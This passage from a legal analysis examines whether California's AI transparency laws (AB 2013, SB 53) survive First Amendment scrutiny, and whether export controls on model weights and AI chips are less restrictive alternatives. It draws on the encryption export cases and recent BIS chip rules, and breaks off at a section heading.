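As the first section explained, Judge Jesus Bernal applied *Central Hudson* in March 2026 and refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his reasons. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that the state was really trying to influence its models' output, but Bernal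 found nothing in the statute to support this. His ruling still allows xAI to prove later that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the appeal. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026 and had published no decision by November 28. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California calls the summaries factual product disclosures and wants a lenient test. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Bernal has paused his own case in the meantime, and developers must still publish their summaries.

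The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI also framed its First Amendment claim "as applied", meaning it sought protection for itself, not a ruling that the law is invalid for everyone. Even so, a published opinion on the level of scrutiny would bind every federal trial judge in California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief urging the court to use a relaxed standard for laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products.

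If the Ninth Circuit keeps applying *Central Hudson*, a challenger to SB 53 could still raise alternatives, but they would matter less than under strict scrutiny. Since 1989 the Supreme Court has required only a reasonable fit between a commercial speech rule and its purpose. The most useful precedent for a developer is *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on advertising compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients. The Court pointed out that the government could have limited how much of these drugs pharmacists sold instead of restricting advertising. A developer could argue that limits on chip exports likewise reduce risk without regulating speech.

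But *Western States* concerned a ban on speech, and courts usually see disclosure as the milder option. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court declined to strike down disclosure rules merely because someone could imagine another way to serve the same purpose, and it described disclosure as an acceptable alternative to suppressing speech. The developer has to argue instead that disclosure is the harsher measure.

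California would also have to decide how to describe the purpose of SB 53. If it said the purpose was to inform consumers, as it does for AB 2013, export controls would no longer be a relevant alternative. But Bernal noted that consumer curiosity is generally not a substantial interest on its own, so California would probably add that the information helps to prevent catastrophes. Preventing catastrophes is a much stronger interest, but relying on it would let the developer propose other ways to prevent them, including export controls.

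### Burdens of proof under strict scrutiny

Two US Supreme Court cases about pornography set out how the comparison works under strict scrutiny. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court considered a federal law on "signal bleed", where scrambled cable channels came through clearly enough for children to see or hear them. The law required cable operators to block sexual channels completely or show them only late at night. Most operators could not block them completely, so in practice the law kept the channels off their systems for two-thirds of the day.

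Playboy proposed relying on another section of the same statute, which required operators to block a channel for any household that asked. The government replied that fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked. The Court saw three possible explanations: household blocking did not work well, few people knew about it, or few people had a problem with signal bleed. Only the first would have justified the law, and the government had not proved it. The government estimated that 29.5 million children were at risk but never checked the figure with a survey. The Court wrote that "the tie goes to free expression" because it considered the evidence at best a draw.

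The US Supreme Court applied the same approach to the internet in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Under the Child Online Protection Act, operators of commercial websites faced fines of $50,000 and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors. They could defend themselves by showing that they had checked visitors' ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. The challengers proposed that parents install filtering software instead. The Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold.

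Filters burdened less speech, because adults could switch them off and nobody faced prison. They might also have worked better. One witness had estimated that 40% of the material came from overseas, which filters could block but the act did not cover. A commission set up by Congress scored two kinds of filter at 6.5 and 7.4 for effectiveness, and two kinds of age check at 5.5 and 5.9. The government pointed out that filters miss some pornography and block some innocent pages, but the Court held that showing flaws was not enough.

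Together, the two decisions give a court these steps:

1. The challenger names a plausible alternative that burdens less speech. It does not have to prove that the alternative works.
2. The government must prove that the alternative would serve its purpose less well than the law does. The law has flaws too, so a list of the alternative's flaws will not do.
3. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the challenger wins.

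The same burdens apply when a challenger asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues. In *Ashcroft*, the Court treated the challengers as likely to win unless the government had shown that their alternatives were less effective. Bernal, by contrast, expected xAI to show that it would probably win under *Central Hudson*. A move to strict scrutiny would therefore change who must produce the evidence as well as the standard the law must meet.

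A developer challenging SB 53 under strict scrutiny could propose export controls as a plausible alternative, and California would then need evidence that those controls would leave more catastrophic risk than its own law. The state could point out that export controls do nothing about a dangerous user in Ohio. The developer could borrow the argument about foreign websites from *Ashcroft* and reply that chip controls restrain foreign companies that a California statute may never reach. The rule that the challenger wins a tie would help the developer more than that argument, because nobody has measured how many catastrophes a safety report prevents. A judge who found both measures equally hard to assess would have to rule for the company.

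Courts compare the burden on speech, not the total cost. Controls on chips may cost American manufacturers billions of dollars in sales, while a safety report takes a developer some staff time. Because a court does not consider the lost sales in this comparison, it could accept that chip controls are much more expensive than SB 53 and still call them less restrictive.

Justice Stephen Breyer objected to this kind of reasoning in his *Ashcroft* dissent. He argued that lawyers and judges can always imagine something a little less restrictive because they do not have to fund their ideas. He wrote that the government should not have to disprove "magic solutions". BIS already runs export controls, but his objection would apply to a developer who proposed controls that no smuggler could evade.

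In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see such material and the check burdens adults only incidentally. He distinguished *Playboy* and *Ashcroft* as cases about laws that effectively banned speech among adults. The availability of filters, which had been decisive in 2004, was therefore no longer enough to defeat an age check.

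*Paxton* leaves the burdens of proof under strict scrutiny unchanged but subjects fewer laws to them. A state that limits model outputs could use the case to argue that nobody has a right to get help making a weapon, and that a safeguard only incidentally burdens users with honest questions. The analogy is loose, because Thomas relied on the states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from children. It is weaker still for SB 53's publication duties, which compel a company to speak rather than limit what anyone can read.

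### *McCullen*, *TikTok* and intermediate scrutiny

A court applying intermediate scrutiny can still strike down a law because milder alternatives exist, as the Supreme Court did in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Massachusetts had made it a crime, with some exceptions, to stand within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic. The law applied both to people who blocked the door and to people who wanted to talk quietly with patients. The state argued that a fixed zone was easier to police than individual behavior.

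Every justice agreed that the law was unconstitutional, though for different reasons. The majority required the state to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that its own choice was more convenient. Massachusetts could have prosecuted people for obstruction or sought injunctions against particular offenders, but it had not seriously tried such tools or considered what had worked elsewhere.

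Eleven years later, the US Supreme Court was much more forgiving in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The government did not dispute that ByteDance could not complete a sale within the 270 days allowed, so the law amounted to a ban on an app with 170 million American users. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the law was meant to keep Americans' data from China and applied regardless of the videos' content.

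The challengers proposed four alternatives: disclosure requirements, limits on sharing data, a security agreement TikTok had negotiated with the government, and the same act's procedure for other foreign-controlled apps. The Court dismissed all four in about a page without comparing how well each would work. It explained that a law under intermediate scrutiny "need not be the least speech-restrictive means". It was enough that the government would achieve its purpose less effectively without the law and that the law was not substantially broader than necessary.

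The Court was also much more willing to accept a prediction than it had been in *Playboy*. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had better ways of getting information. The justices replied that Congress could act on a reasonable inference, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way, and that they owed particular respect to Congress's judgment on national security. A government defending a law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe that has not yet happened would much prefer this standard to *Playboy*'s.

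In *TikTok*, the Court distinguished *McCullen* without overruling it, because the federal government had not ignored milder approaches that were already known to work. Officials had spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating the security agreement before they decided that it was inadequate. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, but he would have upheld the law anyway, partly because the government had explored other options for years and found them insufficient. A government with a record like that may defeat a proposed alternative even under a stricter test.

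A developer relying on *McCullen* would need evidence that export controls already reduce the risk the state is worried about. It would also have to persuade the court that a state can be at fault for neglecting a federal tool. To protect its law, a state could record the milder measures it considered and why it rejected them.

How far California could rely on *TikTok* is uncertain. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow, and it was deferring to Congress on relations with a foreign adversary. A state legislature has a weaker claim to that deference. If Congress passed the Senate draft that places a duty of care on AI companies, the government could cite *TikTok* with more confidence, and a court might reject a developer's proposed alternatives as the Court rejected TikTok's.

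### Three meanings of "narrower"

People who call export controls narrower than a domestic duty may mean that the controls reach fewer people, burden less speech or fit the danger more closely. A measure can be narrower in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a company has a chatbot with 9 million users in the United States and 1 million abroad, and 90 of the US users and 10 of the users abroad want help making a nerve agent. Lawmakers are considering three measures.

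| Measure | Who it restricts | Speech it burdens | Effect on the 100 dangerous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | The company | Ten pages a year that the company must write | Stops nobody directly, but may lead the company to improve its safeguards |
| Cut off users abroad | The company and 1 million users | Every conversation those users would have had | Stops 10 |
| Refuse questions about making nerve agents | The company and 10 million users | A few hundred questions from chemists and novelists | Stops 80, because 20 find a way around it |

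Cutting off users abroad restricts far fewer people than the refusal rule, but it burdens much more speech, because those users lose help with homework and recipes as well as nerve agents. It also fits the danger poorly, since 90 of the 100 dangerous users are in the country. The refusal rule applies to everyone but affects very few legitimate conversations.

Courts compare only measures that would serve the government's purpose, and they mainly ask which one burdens less speech. Fit matters because a law that fails to address the problem, or restricts much that is unrelated to it, burdens speech for little benefit. The number of people restricted matters only as a rough guide to how much speech is lost.

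A law that applies to very few speakers may look suspicious. In *Playboy*, the US Supreme Court objected that the signal bleed law applied only to sexual channels and that one of its sponsors had mentioned Playboy by name. The TikTok law named a single company, and the Court accepted this only because TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control set it apart. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to a handful of large developers. California should defend that choice by pointing to the risks their models pose, because covering few developers does not by itself make the law narrowly tailored.

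A court would also give some people's speech less weight than others'. In a footnote to *TikTok*, the Court repeated that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A judge might therefore give little weight to the conversations that users abroad would lose in the example, which would strengthen the case for export controls as the less restrictive measure. The judge would still have to consider the company's right to speak to people abroad, if the model's answers count as the company's speech, and the interests of Americans who want to hear from those people.

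If lawmakers in the example restricted chip exports instead, they would burden almost no speech. But the restriction would not stop any of the 100 people from using a chatbot that already runs on American servers. A developer would have to show that chip controls prevent some other part of the danger, and that this part is large enough to make up for the difference.

### Alternatives already in force

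BIS was already restricting exports of advanced chips when California passed SB 53, so the state can argue that it still saw a risk with those controls in place. Breyer argued similarly in *Ashcroft* that filters were part of the status quo, not an alternative to the law, because parents could already buy them when Congress acted. "It is always less restrictive to do nothing than to do something," he wrote. He would have asked whether the new law significantly improved on what existed.

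The majority disagreed. It thought a court could justify any restriction on speech if it asked only whether the law added something to existing rules. It also pointed out that Congress could do more to promote filters, so the alternative went beyond the status quo. *Playboy* supports this approach, because the alternative there was an existing rule with better publicity. A developer could likewise propose stronger export controls than those now in force. It would have to specify the changes, such as more inspectors or a wider list of restricted chips, so that the court could compare a definite alternative with SB 53.

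The developer could instead argue that SB 53 adds too little to existing controls. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) partly supports this argument. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, although the industry already rated its games and encouraged shops to check buyers' ages. About 20% of underage buyers could still get games rated for adults. The Supreme Court struck down the law and called the remaining gap "modest". It wrote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goal.

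With this argument, the developer disputes the state's need for the law and does not have to propose a replacement. The argument's strength depends on how much risk the existing controls remove and how severe the remaining risk is. A 20% gap may be tolerable when the harm is a teenager buying a violent game, but it would be much harder to call modest if it could allow an attack that killed thousands of people.

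## Export licenses as restraints on speech: the cryptography cases

A developer that proposes export controls as a less restrictive alternative has to show that they burden less speech than a safety duty does. This is hardest for controls on source code, model weights or access, which normally work through licenses. The US government required export licenses for encryption software in the 1990s. Most of what American judges have said about export licenses and free speech comes from the lawsuits over that requirement and from a few prosecutions for sending military data abroad.

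### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed exports of encryption under the Arms Export Control Act. The act lets the President list "defense articles" that require an export license, and the list included cryptographic software alongside tanks and body armor. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use strong encryption to hide messages that American intelligence agencies could otherwise read.

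Philip Karn, a software engineer, tested the controls in 1994 with two requests to the State Department, which Judge Charles Richey (1996) describes in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. In February Karn asked about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied in less than three weeks that the book was outside its controls. In March he asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department told him that it was a defense article. He appealed twice within the department and received the final refusal in June 1995, fifteen months after his request. The refusal letter said that the department controlled the diskette because of what the software on it could do (State Department 1995).

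On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of export controls on nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, according to the State Department's *Supplemental Brief for the Appellees* (1996). Commerce issued its own rules in December. They still treated code on paper differently from code on disk, but Commerce reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could easily scan.

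The new rules were also stricter for encryption than for other software. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as an export if a foreigner could reach it, even a foreigner inside the United States. A programmer therefore needed an export license to publish encryption code online for American readers.

### Bernstein and the Freedman safeguards

Judge Fletcher reviewed the Commerce rules in the 1999 *Bernstein* opinion, which the Ninth Circuit later withdrew. After deciding that encryption source code was expression, she examined how officials chose who could publish it.

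Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no more specific guidance. Judge Fletcher thought this was little better than no limit at all. When the government assured the court that its officials would not discriminate by content, she replied that the Supreme Court does not let a licensing scheme depend on officials' good faith, because people may censor themselves even if nobody ever abuses the power. She cited a 1996 National Research Council study in which software vendors said they had good reason to keep quiet about their frustration with export regulators, because they were at the regulators' mercy.

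Fletcher then turned to procedure, where the leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed one without doing so, and the state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction and listed three safeguards that a censorship system needs. The encryption rules failed to provide them:

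- *A short, fixed time limit.* Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. After a referral there was no deadline. If Commerce refused, its own appeals process had to finish only "within a reasonable time".
- *Prompt access to a court.* The rules stated that the department's final decisions were not subject to judicial review.
- *The burden on the government.* Under *Freedman*, the censor must go to court to suppress the speech and must prove its case there. Commerce could simply refuse a license and leave the applicant to find a way around the refusal.

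The panel found it enough that the encryption rules applied directly to scientific expression, left officials free to refuse licenses, and lacked the required safeguards. It did not decide whether the rules were content-based or which level of scrutiny applied.

The judges disagreed about the exception for printed code. In his dissent, Judge Nelson argued that the government was plainly not trying to suppress ideas, because it let academics print articles containing source code. Judge Patel, whose 1997 decision the panel was reviewing, had thought the exception "makes little or no sense", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)*. She pointed out that a scholar working with encryption code needed permission for ordinary activities such as teaching a class, speaking at a conference or writing to colleagues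 over the internet.

### *Karn* and controls on function

Richey had upheld the State Department's version of the controls in March 1996. He assumed that the source code on Karn's diskette was speech, including the comments that programmers had written in it for human readers. He found the control content-neutral because officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and did not object to any idea on the diskette. He therefore applied the *O'Brien* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny named after a 1968 case about burning draft cards.

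Karn argued that the control achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this argument because he regarded it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which judges have neither the skill nor the authority to review. He added that the government had not stopped Karn from spreading information about cryptography by other means. Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use than the disk, and Richey found this enough to make it rational to treat the two differently.

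In December 1996, Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the State Department's licensing of encryption was an unlawful prior restraint. Richey had focused on the purpose of the control, while Patel, like Fletcher after her, focused on the power it gave officials. A rule with an innocent purpose can still let an official favor friends and punish critics, and Richey did not test the software license against *Freedman*. No appeals court resolved the conflict. Licensing moved to Commerce while Karn's appeal was pending, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in an unpublished order, *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997).

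Richey's deference is less useful to an AI developer challenging SB 53 than it looks. It would help the federal government defend an export control against a lawsuit, but the developer is offering the control as a substitute for California's law. A judge who declines to examine whether export controls work has no basis for finding that they work as well as that law does.

### Military data for foreign buyers

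The defendants in the leading criminal cases had not published anything. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), an aerospace company agreed to give a French firm technical help with a tape-wrapping program. The State Department refused the export licenses, and the company sent the information anyway. A jury convicted the company and Vernon Edler. Judge Ely reports that the company was fined $25,000 and that Edler received a suspended prison term on condition that he spend ten weekends in a jail-type institution.

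The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial but upheld the licensing system by reading it narrowly. Under that reading, the rules covered only data that was significantly and directly related to particular items on the munitions list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter violated the rules only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. The court held that the rules, so limited, controlled the conduct of helping foreign companies obtain military equipment and did not interfere with protected speech.

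In the more recent *USA v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man involved in an attempt to take specifications for a quiet drive system for US Navy ships to China. The court reasoned that the Arms Export Control Act was substantially related to an important government interest, which is the language of intermediate scrutiny. It also approved the instruction that jurors could convict only if prosecutors proved the documents were not in the public domain. According to *Firearm “Gag Order” Bound to Miss its Mark*, the test the court applied also requires clear standards to limit the licensing official's discretion. The article adds that the few courts to consider the arms export rules have generally found them content-neutral and constitutional.

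*Chi Mak* would be binding precedent in a developer's suit in California, whereas the *Bernstein* opinion binds no court. But *Chi Mak* concerned a conviction for trying to pass naval secrets to a foreign government, so it does not settle whether the United States could require a company to get a license before publishing something to the world.

### The Justice Department's doubts

In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises other agencies on the law, wrote to President Carter's science adviser about cryptography. The office concluded that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas and lacked meaningful safeguards, according to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. The office suggested that the department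 define more precisely when it would refuse a license, and that the government take on the burden of getting prompt court review whenever it blocked a communication.

When the State Department proposed new rules, it did not adopt the court procedure. The office reviewed the proposal in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), which distinguishes three situations:

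- *Helping a foreign enterprise under a contract or similar arrangement.* The government may require a license, as in *Edler*. The office compared this to a conspiracy, in which one person gives another the information needed to rob a bank.
- *Promoting a sale.* A license requirement would probably survive, because advertising gets less protection. But the office warned that information does not become commercial speech just because someone charges for it.
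- *Sharing information with no tie to a foreign enterprise.* Examples are a university lecturer, or an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. A license requirement is presumptively unconstitutional here, even if the speaker has reason to know that someone may take the information abroad and use it to make weapons. The office made an exception for grave and immediate threats.

Later that month the office applied the same analysis to the Commerce Department's draft rules on technical data. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) found a "considerable likelihood" that courts would strike down the rules as too broad. The office doubted that the government could require a professor to get a license before teaching foreign students something that might help overhaul a computer chip. It advised requiring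 licenses only for exports very likely to cause grave harm.

The office also suggested that Commerce could drop the license, let people seek its advice, and rely on punishing exporters who knew or intended that the result would probably harm national security. It thought such a rule could cover far more conduct than a licensing scheme could. An AI developer could propose one as its less restrictive alternative and so avoid *Freedman* altogether. But a company that had to guess whether a release was a crime might hold back more than one that could ask for a clear answer.

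These advisory memos do not bind courts. The State Department told Karn that they concerned technical data, not software, and the government could likewise argue that they do not cover model weights. If a court treated weights as speech, the three situations would be a useful guide. A company that sends its closed weights to a foreign customer under a contract is close to *Edler*, while a university lab that posts weights alongside a paper is closer to the lecturer.

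### Notices and the published exclusion

In January 2000, the Commerce Department stopped requiring a license to post publicly available encryption source code online, provided that the government received the web address or a copy by the time of posting. In 2021, BIS dropped this notice requirement, except for code that uses non-standard cryptography.

The 2000 rule is some evidence against the third premise. To burden publication less, officials replaced a license requirement with a duty to tell the government the code's web address. SB 53 requires much more than that, but its transparency report works similarly, because the developer publishes the report and can then release the model without waiting for approval.

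The published exclusion had kept most other software from facing this problem. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, unclassified technology and software count as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Publishing includes putting material in a library, distributing it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. A researcher may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it. A separate exclusion covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, which addresses much of what the Justice Department objected to in 1981.

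It is unclear whether the Constitution requires the published exclusion. Justice Department lawyers wrote in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) that they "cannot conceive of circumstances" in which the government could restrict the export of information already in the public domain. Five years later, in *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey, III*, Judge William Norris (1989) upheld the conviction of a man who sold technical data about aircraft. Posey had argued that anyone could use a freedom of information request to get the data he sent abroad, but the court rejected that defense and cited *Edler*, in a passage quoted in *First amendment and ITARs* (1993), a post to an internet mailing list. *Posey* suggests that the government has some power over the export of public information, at least when the information is military.

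BIS has already used such a power over computer files. Andrew Huang's article on 3D-printed guns describes the earlier events. In May 2013 the State Department warned Defense Distributed that its pistol files might fall under the arms export rules. The company took them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The company sued in 2015, and the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, citing the public interest in national security. The department settled in July 2018, after a five-year dispute over files that Americans could mostly use legally at home. When Commerce took over most gun files in 2020, BIS added an exception to section 734.7 that keeps files posted online under the controls if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

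BIS could try to write a similar exception for model weights. The controls would then cover more of the danger but would require a license to publish, as the encryption rules did. A developer therefore can't defend the third premise by citing the exclusion and then defend the fourth by assuming that BIS will remove that exclusion.

### Today's licenses under the same test

Officials still have wide discretion. The regulations set a presumption for some exports, such as denial for certain destinations, which tells applicants more than the old encryption rules did. For many others, BIS and other agencies decide case by case whether the export fits national security and foreign policy interests, much as they did in 1999. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. EFF objected to the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models on similar grounds, arguing that export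 controls are especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. It thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption.

The deadlines have hardly changed. The regulations still give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. Some delays, such as waiting for more information from the applicant, do not count toward the 90 days. Internal appeals still have no firm deadline.

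Congress has also kept most of these decisions away from judges. ECRA exempts BIS from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let a company sue over an arbitrary or unsupported decision. The law BIS relied on in the 1990s had a similar exemption. Richey cites a case in which the Ninth Circuit relied on that exemption in refusing to review whether a company's laser mirrors were on the control list.

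In *Karn*, both sides agreed that a comparable bar in the Arms Export Control Act did not block constitutional claims. They relied on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee raise constitutional claims even though he could not use the Administrative Procedure Act. An AI company could therefore bring a First Amendment challenge to a license refusal. But the company would have to start the lawsuit, a burden *Freedman* puts on the government, and the refusal could stay in force for months or years before a decision.

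A government lawyer would reply that *Freedman* does not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in a city park decided after *Bernstein*, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. A court could reach the same conclusion about an export control on weights if it regarded the control as a rule about what the weights can do, as Richey regarded the control on Karn's diskette.

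This reply is strong, but *Thomas* still requires adequate standards for officials and effective judicial review. Under today's rules, a license requirement for publishing weights would have trouble meeting either condition. The objection fails if the First Amendment does not cover weights, and it is weak against a license requirement for a private sale to a foreign company.

### Speech to foreign audiences

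Export controls also affect people who have First Amendment rights, though defenders of the controls may say that they burden only foreigners. Those defenders could cite *TikTok*, which confirmed that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the Justice Department's 1981 view that foreign arms makers generally have no constitutional right to receive information from Americans.

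The Justice Department accepted in 1981 that the First Amendment protects an American's right to communicate with foreigners, including citizens of hostile countries. If a model's answers are its developer's speech, an order to stop answering people in Germany restricts an American company's speech. Salib and colleagues argue that the answers are not the developer's speech, in which case the developer could not object on this ground.

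Americans also have a right to hear from people abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices thought that having to ask would deter people from receiving the mail. An American scientist whose collaborators in Japan lose access to a model could argue that the order cuts off part of their exchange with her. The claim is indirect, because the collaborators can still write to her without the model. The right also has limits at the border. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court acknowledged American professors' interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person but upheld the government's refusal to let him into the country.

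Foreign nationals living in the United States have free speech rights, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), but those rights are not always equal to a citizen's. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by people in the country on temporary visas, and the Supreme Court affirmed. The deemed export rule can keep a foreign engineer in California from reading technical material, but the government has a weaker reason to do that than to keep foreigners out of elections.

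### A license compared with a report

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and wants to publish its weights. Suppose that SB 53 applies and that BIS has added an exception to the exclusion for published information, so the weights also need an export license.

| | SB 53 transparency report | Export license |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must write | A public report, with risk summaries if the developer is large | A confidential application |
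| When it can release the model | As soon as it has published the report | When BIS approves, which may take more than 90 days or never happen |
| Who must go to court in a dispute | The state, to collect a fine | The developer, to overturn a refusal |

A publication duty makes the developer say something it might prefer not to say, but a license requirement can stop it from publishing the weights at all, which is a much larger burden if the weights are speech. Because a public website cannot easily separate Americans from foreigners, a developer without a license would probably have to withhold the weights from everyone, including American researchers who want to study the model. An export control that delays or prevents a public release would therefore be unlikely to qualify as a less restrictive alternative to a publication duty.

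The developer can reply that courts review controls on what code does leniently. Richey upheld the control on Karn's diskette under intermediate scrutiny, and the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* chose the same test for encryption code. On this view, a license burdens speech only incidentally, whereas SB 53 requires the company to speak and dictates the topics. A judge who cared mainly about the kind of burden could consider the license milder, even if it kept far more people from communicating.

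But lenient review helps show only that an export control is constitutional, and the third premise requires more than that. A rule can survive intermediate scrutiny and still suppress more speech than another rule would. When the Supreme Court compared filters with age checks in *Ashcroft*, it looked at the practical effect on speakers and readers, such as whether adults could still see the material. By that standard, a company that can publish its model as soon as it has written a report is less restricted than one that has to wait for permission.

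The developer could instead propose a narrower export control. A license for private transfers of closed weights to foreign companies would burden little protected speech under *Edler*, and a limit on chip exports would burden even less. A judge could reasonably find either less restrictive than a duty to publish risk assessments. The developer would then have to prevail on the fourth premise with a control that does not cover published models or domestic users.

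## Chip export controls: what they restrict and what they have achieved

Of the export controls a developer might propose, limits on chips burden speech the least. Chips are equipment and express no ideas, so a court would probably treat a ban on selling them to a data center in Shanghai as ordinary trade regulation. That makes the third premise easy to defend. It is much harder to show that chip controls achieve enough to satisfy the fourth premise.

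### Hardware as a means of speech

The Supreme Court has sometimes protected the materials that speech depends on. In *Minneapolis Star and Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A cloud company could argue that restricting AI chips is like restricting ink, because chips also express nothing themselves but are needed to write with a language model.

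The comparison between chip controls and Minnesota's tax on paper and ink is weak. Minnesota had singled out the press, and because it exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each year, only a few large newspapers paid. BIS instead selects chips by how fast they calculate, and the same chips are used to forecast weather and search for new drugs. Chip controls more closely resemble the law in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), where the Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing an adult bookstore where prostitution took place, since the law had nothing to do with books. In addition, most of the buyers blocked by chip controls are foreign companies abroad, which have no First Amendment rights.

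Americans who use Chinese models have a somewhat better objection. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and if the controls work, those models will be worse or fewer. Under *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda in the mail, Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. But the post office was holding mail that already existed, whereas chip controls leave Americans free to download whatever a Chinese company publishes. A court is unlikely to recognize a right to a better model that nobody has trained.

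The chip rules still impose a small burden because they also cover related technology, and the deemed export rule can therefore limit what engineers in the United States tell foreign colleagues. A developer who wants to call the burden negligible should propose limits on hardware alone.

### How the controls work

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The regulations now rely on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data center chip to China requires a license if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

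The 2022 controls applied only to high-performance chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as its restricted chips but had slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a test of performance relative to chip area, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by combining many small, dense chips.

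Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still control them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A factory in Taiwan that ships an advanced AI chip to China can need an American license even if the chip never enters the United States. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this power, including to some foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

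A Chinese company could also order chips from a foreign factory through a front company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Under the rule, when a designer that BIS has not approved or authorized orders certain advanced chips, the factory must presume that they are controlled data center chips unless it can show otherwise.

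Other rules depend on what the buyer will do with a chip. On May 13, 2025, the day BIS announced that it was abandoning the AI diffusion rule, it also published three guidance documents, which Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes:

- A policy statement warned that supplying chips or services to train AI models for Chinese companies could require a license, if the supplier knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
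- A notice about Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors, said that their makers had probably broken US export law. Anyone who used them without permission, anywhere in the world, therefore risked a penalty.
- A list of warning signs told exporters when to investigate a customer. One example was a customer that had never bought such chips before October 2022.

The guidance makes it harder for a seller to claim ignorance, although it is not regulation. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter that ignores a warning sign can be liable without being certain where the chips were going.

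### What companies may sell to China

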